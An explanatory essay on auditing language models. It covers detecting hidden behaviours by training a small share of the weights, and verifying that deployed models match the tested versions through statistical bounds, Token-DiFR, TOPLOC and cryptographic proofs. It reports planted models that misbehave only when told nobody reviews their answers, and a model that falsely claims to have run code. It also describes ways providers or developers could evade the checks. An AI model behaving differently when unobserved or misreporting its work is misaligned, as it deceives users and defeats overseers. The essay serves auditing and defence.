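An auditor who can train a model may be able to detect a hidden behavior without finding its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (November 2026) proposed training the model briefly on examples of the suspected behavior. If the model already behaves that way in some hidden context, it should need less training to do so everywhere.

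The auditor updates only a randomly chosen share $p$ of the trainable weights, usually for 100 steps. Another language model then scores how strongly the answers to new prompts show the behavior. Dividing this score by the score after training all the weights gives

$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a share } p}{\text{score after training all the weights}}.$$

The auditor compares $R$ with its value for a similar model that lacks the behavior, or for unrelated behaviors in the same model. The value of $p$ must be large enough that some models learn the behavior, but small enough that not all of them do.

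The researchers first made five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One failed to warn users about obvious dangers. Ten attacks designed to expose hidden behavior worked equally often on these models and on well-behaved controls. Training 5% of the weights separated all five from their controls. Without controls, the auditor could compare how readily each model learned the five behaviors. Every model except one that left tasks unfinished learned its own hidden behavior almost completely and the other behaviors much less well.

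Examples of a related behavior can be enough to distinguish a trained model from the original. Kane and colleagues tested seven AuditBench models, chosen because they showed their hidden behaviors relatively clearly. For a model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, they used examples that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. The method separated the seven models from the original Qwen3-14B most clearly when it updated 10% to 20% of the LoRA weights.

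It also worked on behaviors that nobody had planted. A large automated prompt search by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the LoRA weights trained, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

This contrast may partly reflect safety training, which could make a model slower to learn abuse or drug advice whether or not it has a hidden tendency toward them. A test on Gemma 3 27B, which sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation, avoids this problem. The model learned to express distress readily with 5% of the LoRA weights trained, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds.

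The runs on the five Qwen3-8B models and their controls averaged about 18 minutes on one H100 chip. At that rate, testing one behavior on a suspect model and a control, with eight values of $p$ and three repeats, would take about 14 hours. Unlike with random search, the time doesn't increase when the trigger is rarer, although a rarer trigger might leave a weaker trace in the weights.

The auditor must already suspect a behavior and have examples of it. A positive result doesn't reveal the trigger, so it gives no prompt that others could use to check the finding. Kane and colleagues have not measured the method's error rates or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

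A dishonest developer might also try to block the training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes its weights. An auditor would probably notice, because the model would fail to learn the control behaviors too.

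## Whether an evaluation still holds for the deployed model

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta released got a high score on the leaderboard LMArena. LMArena shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and ranks the models by their votes. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the public model and reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. After users asked questions, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

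LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in them. LMArena also added the public version to its leaderboard, and Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that it ranked below rivals that were months old.

Safety tests can have the same problem, because developers often run them before release and may change the model afterwards. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the API will keep serving it. A test result still holds if the deployed model is the one tested, or if it behaves so similarly that its score can't differ much.

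### How far a score can move

Suppose a test gives every answer $y$ a score $s(y)$ between 0 and 1. If $A$ is the tested model and $B$ the deployed one, the difference between their expected scores on prompt $x$ is

$$\sum_y s(y)\,\bigl(B_x(y)-A_x(y)\bigr)\le \mathrm{TV}(A_x,B_x).$$

The sum is largest when $s$ is 1 for every answer that B gives more often than A and 0 for all the others. It then equals the total variation distance (TV), by definition. Swapping the models gives the same limit in the other direction. Averaging over the test's own prompts $P$ gives

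$$|\text{score}(B)-\text{score}(A)|\le \bar d_P(A,B).$$

If the average-prompt distance is 0.02, the expected scores of the tested and deployed models can differ by at most 2 percentage points. With the same prompts and grader, a model that scored 90% in testing would score between 88% and 92% after deployment, apart from sampling error. The coin-toss prompt shows that the limit can't be any lower in general. If "heads" scores 1 and "tails" scores 0, the two models score 50% and 80%, and this difference of 30 percentage points is the largest that a TV of 0.3 allows.

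However, two percentage points is a large difference for a rare failure. If the tested model gave a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, a deployed model at a distance of 0.02 could give one up to 2.1% of the time, which is 21 times as often.

The distance must also cover everything the grader sees. Some tests give a model ten attempts at each task and count a success if any attempt works. If the distance for one attempt is 0.02, the distance for ten independent attempts can be as large as $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 0.18, so the score could move by up to about 18 percentage points.

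### Prompts outside the test and long answers

The bound applies only to the test's prompts. If those prompts are all in English, the bound doesn't limit how much the model's behavior in French may have changed.

Users may also send the same kinds of prompts as the test, but in different proportions. This multiplies the bound by at most the largest ratio of any prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in the test. If that ratio is ten, a distance of 0.02 allows the average score in use to change by up to 20 points.

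For long answers, the bound is often too loose to be useful, even when the weights are identical. Price and colleagues compared two engines that served the same weights, and the TV between the engines' 500-token stories was 0.586. Under the bound, a score on those stories could differ by up to 59 points between the engines, although nothing suggests that one engine's stories are worse.

A model's wording can change a lot while its benchmark scores barely change. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted Qwen2.5-32B to integer arithmetic and compared it with the 16-bit original. On passages from Wikipedia, the two versions had different most likely next tokens at 13.7% of positions. At that rate, long answers at temperature 0 would almost never match word for word, so the TV would be close to 1. Yet accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 88.6% to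 88.0% on a set of math word problems.

A tester can get a tighter bound by grading the answers and comparing the grades. In a pass-or-fail test, the TV between the two models' grades on a prompt equals the difference between their pass rates. But measuring that difference requires running the test again on the deployed model, so the distance between answers saves work mainly when answers are short. For long answers, a tester should either repeat the test or look for evidence that the model is the same.

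### Evidence that the model is the same

Any such evidence has to refer to the version that was tested. An evaluator should record a hash of the weights, which is a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, along with the system prompt, the sampling settings and any filters. Without that record, knowing exactly what an endpoint serves may not show whether the evaluation applies to it. In April 2025, a customer could have confirmed that an endpoint served the public Maverick, but LMArena's score of 1417 came from testing a different model.

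The table compares five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the provider supplies | What the checker needs | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside statistical test | Ordinary API access | Answers from a reference model | Any difference on the test prompts is too small for the test to detect reliably |
| Token-DiFR | The random seed and the sampling method | The weights | The model and settings produced these tokens |
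| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | The weights | The model has this internal activity when it reads this text |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof for each answer | A commitment to the weights | The committed model computed the answer |
| Attested hardware | A signed report from the chip | Trust in the hardware | The chip ran the reported software |

Statistical tests run by outsiders often cost less than a dollar, but they assume that the provider treats test queries like any others. The other methods need some cooperation from the provider, but they can check answers that real customers received.

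### Repeating the model's random choices

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, which checks an answer against a trusted copy of the model. Many inference engines add random noise, scaled by the temperature, to every token's logit and choose the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise. If the provider uses a known seed, a verifier who has the weights can recompute the logits, add the same noise and find the token the model should have chosen.

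Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the correct token is "no". If the provider returned "yes", that token gets a score of 0.3, the gap between the totals. A matching token scores 0. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with the averages from servers known to be honest.

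*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting a milder change, storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider does no extra computing, and the verifier can process a finished text in one pass, which is three to five times faster than writing it. Checking 10,000 tokens therefore costs a few cents at typical prices.

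The seed makes cheating harder. A simpler check without a seed measures how probable the provider's tokens are under the genuine model, but a provider running a quantized copy can pass it by adjusting the temperature until the average probability matches the genuine model's. Karvonen and colleagues tried this attack and found that Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

Honest servers sometimes differ enough to hide a small change. When the honest baseline included different types of chip, the standard version of Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the same model, the difference between two widely used inference programs was about as large as the difference made by the 8-bit working memory. The verifier has to decide whether to treat servers that differ by that much as running the same model.

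Token-DiFR works without a seed at temperature 0 because no token is chosen at random. If customers check only at that temperature, a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model there and a cheaper one at every other temperature. To check answers at other temperatures, customers need the provider to disclose its sampling method and let them set the seed. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use the method on closed models, though a developer can use it to check its own servers.

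### Comparing internal activity

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal activity instead of its choice of tokens. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and encodes them, with their positions, as a polynomial that fits into 258 bytes. Storing the layer's full output for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether its largest values agree. Large values change less than small ones when a different chip does the arithmetic, so the check tolerates differences in hardware.

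TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt and precision that Ong and colleagues tried, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues report that its single fixed threshold misses small changes such as quantization. For 16-bit models, the threshold allows up to 38 of the 128 values to disagree in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. A classifier they trained on TOPLOC's measurements detected 4-bit quantization from a few tokens, so the measurements contain enough information and the weakness is in the threshold.

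Activation-DiFR compresses the model's internal activity with a random projection that the provider and verifier share. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Neither method shows that the genuine model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer with another model, run the genuine model over the finished text and send the matching internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider has little to gain from this, since it still has to run the genuine model. But the provider might still save some computing time, because a model reads a text several times faster than it writes one. An evaluator worried about altered answers rather than cost-cutting should combine this check with Token-DiFR.

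### Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't need the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights, and then proves for each answer that a model with those weights computed it from the prompt. The proof turns the computation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree differ at almost every point, so checking a few random points exposes a false result with near certainty. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also keeps the weights secret.

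Published estimates of proving time vary widely. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, because they counted the full proving time once for each token. Solberg's comparison of the systems implies that one zkLLM proof covers about 2,000 tokens, which would reduce the time to about 15 minutes. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the smaller Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to check it, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

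Newer systems are faster. Solberg's Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, depending on how many there are. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

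FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026, keeps the weights secret. Solberg reports that it handles a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof checks a single token, and the system doesn't check random sampling. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a valid proof of the shorter reply.

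Sable's proofs need an exactly defined computation, but ordinary floating-point results depend on the order of addition. Sable therefore proves that answers came from the integer version of Qwen, which scored 1.4 points lower than the original on MMLU. If an evaluator tested the 16-bit original, a valid Sable proof would show that the customer is using a different model. For the evaluation to apply, the evaluator has to test the integer version and the provider has to serve it.

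*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to avoid this by proving answers from ordinary servers, including those with random sampling and closed weights. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* instead checks activity along a path through the network. Committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the 3.4-megabyte proof took 12 milliseconds. This method saves time by opening only part of the computation to inspection, but the proof has to include the weights for that part.

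Attested hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signed report of which software the chip ran. The verifier has to trust that the hardware is secure and that nobody has extracted its signing key. The report identifies the model only if it also covers the weights, for example if the software checks their hash when loading them.

Even the strongest of these methods may not cover the whole system that customers use. A proof for a model doesn't cover a filter that rewrites its answers afterwards, and the Grok incidents of 2025 came from changes to the system around the model rather than to its weights.

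### A rule that ties the tested version to the released one

LMArena, now called Arena, responded to the Maverick episode by updating its policies. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, a developer can have a score on the leaderboard as soon as its model launches on the site. The developer must first confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until a new evaluation.

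The rule depends on the developer's word unless somebody checks. Arena could check by sending prompts from the original votes to the public API and applying a two-sample test to the answers. A model with identical weights might still fail, because Arena lets developers choose a system prompt for the evaluation of a public model. A customer who calls the same model without that prompt may get different answers.

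### Deciding what to test again

The right amount of retesting depends on what changed and on which results the change could affect. The following is a reasonable starting point.

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New servers, with the same weights and settings | Nothing, if a sample of answers passes a check such as Token-DiFR |
| Quantized weights | Tests with results near their limit, and tests with long answers |
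| New system prompt or filter | Tests of how the finished product behaves |
| New tools or more time to reason | Tests of what the model is able to do, and of how it uses the tools |
| Fine-tuning | Everything |
| A change that the provider can't explain | Everything |

Pape and colleagues found that hidden default settings can change benchmark scores, so a model needs to be checked on a new server even if its weights are the same.

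Quantization usually has a small effect on average scores, but it can change how a model answers. Solberg's integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 92.2% on the math problems, compared with 93.9% for the original. It began 527 of its 1,319 answers by reasoning step by step, while the original did so in 92. A safety test that depends on the form of the answer could give a different result for the quantized model than for the original.

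A new system prompt doesn't change what the weights can do, so if an evaluator tested a model without filters and found that it can't help design a weapon, that result still holds. Results about refusals no longer hold, since the prompt may tell the model what to refuse. A fine-tuned model needs a full evaluation because even training on tasks unrelated to safety can make a model more toxic, as Richter and colleagues found in their audits.

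Suppose an auditor sent a model 2,000 harmful requests, drawn at random from a larger collection, and the model complied with 20 of them, or 1%. The highest acceptable rate is 3%. The provider now wants to replace the model with a quantized version.

At 95% confidence, the original model's true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which leaves a margin of 1.5 percentage points. The old result would be enough if the auditor could show that the average-prompt distance on these requests was below 0.015. That is unrealistic for free-text answers of several hundred tokens, since even a change of engine can produce a far larger distance.

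The auditor should therefore run a smaller version of the test on 500 new requests from the same collection. If the quantized model complies with eight or fewer, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true compliance rate is below 3%. A model whose true rate is still 1% has about a 93% chance of passing. If the quantized model complies with nine or more, the auditor should repeat the full test on 2,000 new requests before the provider makes the switch.
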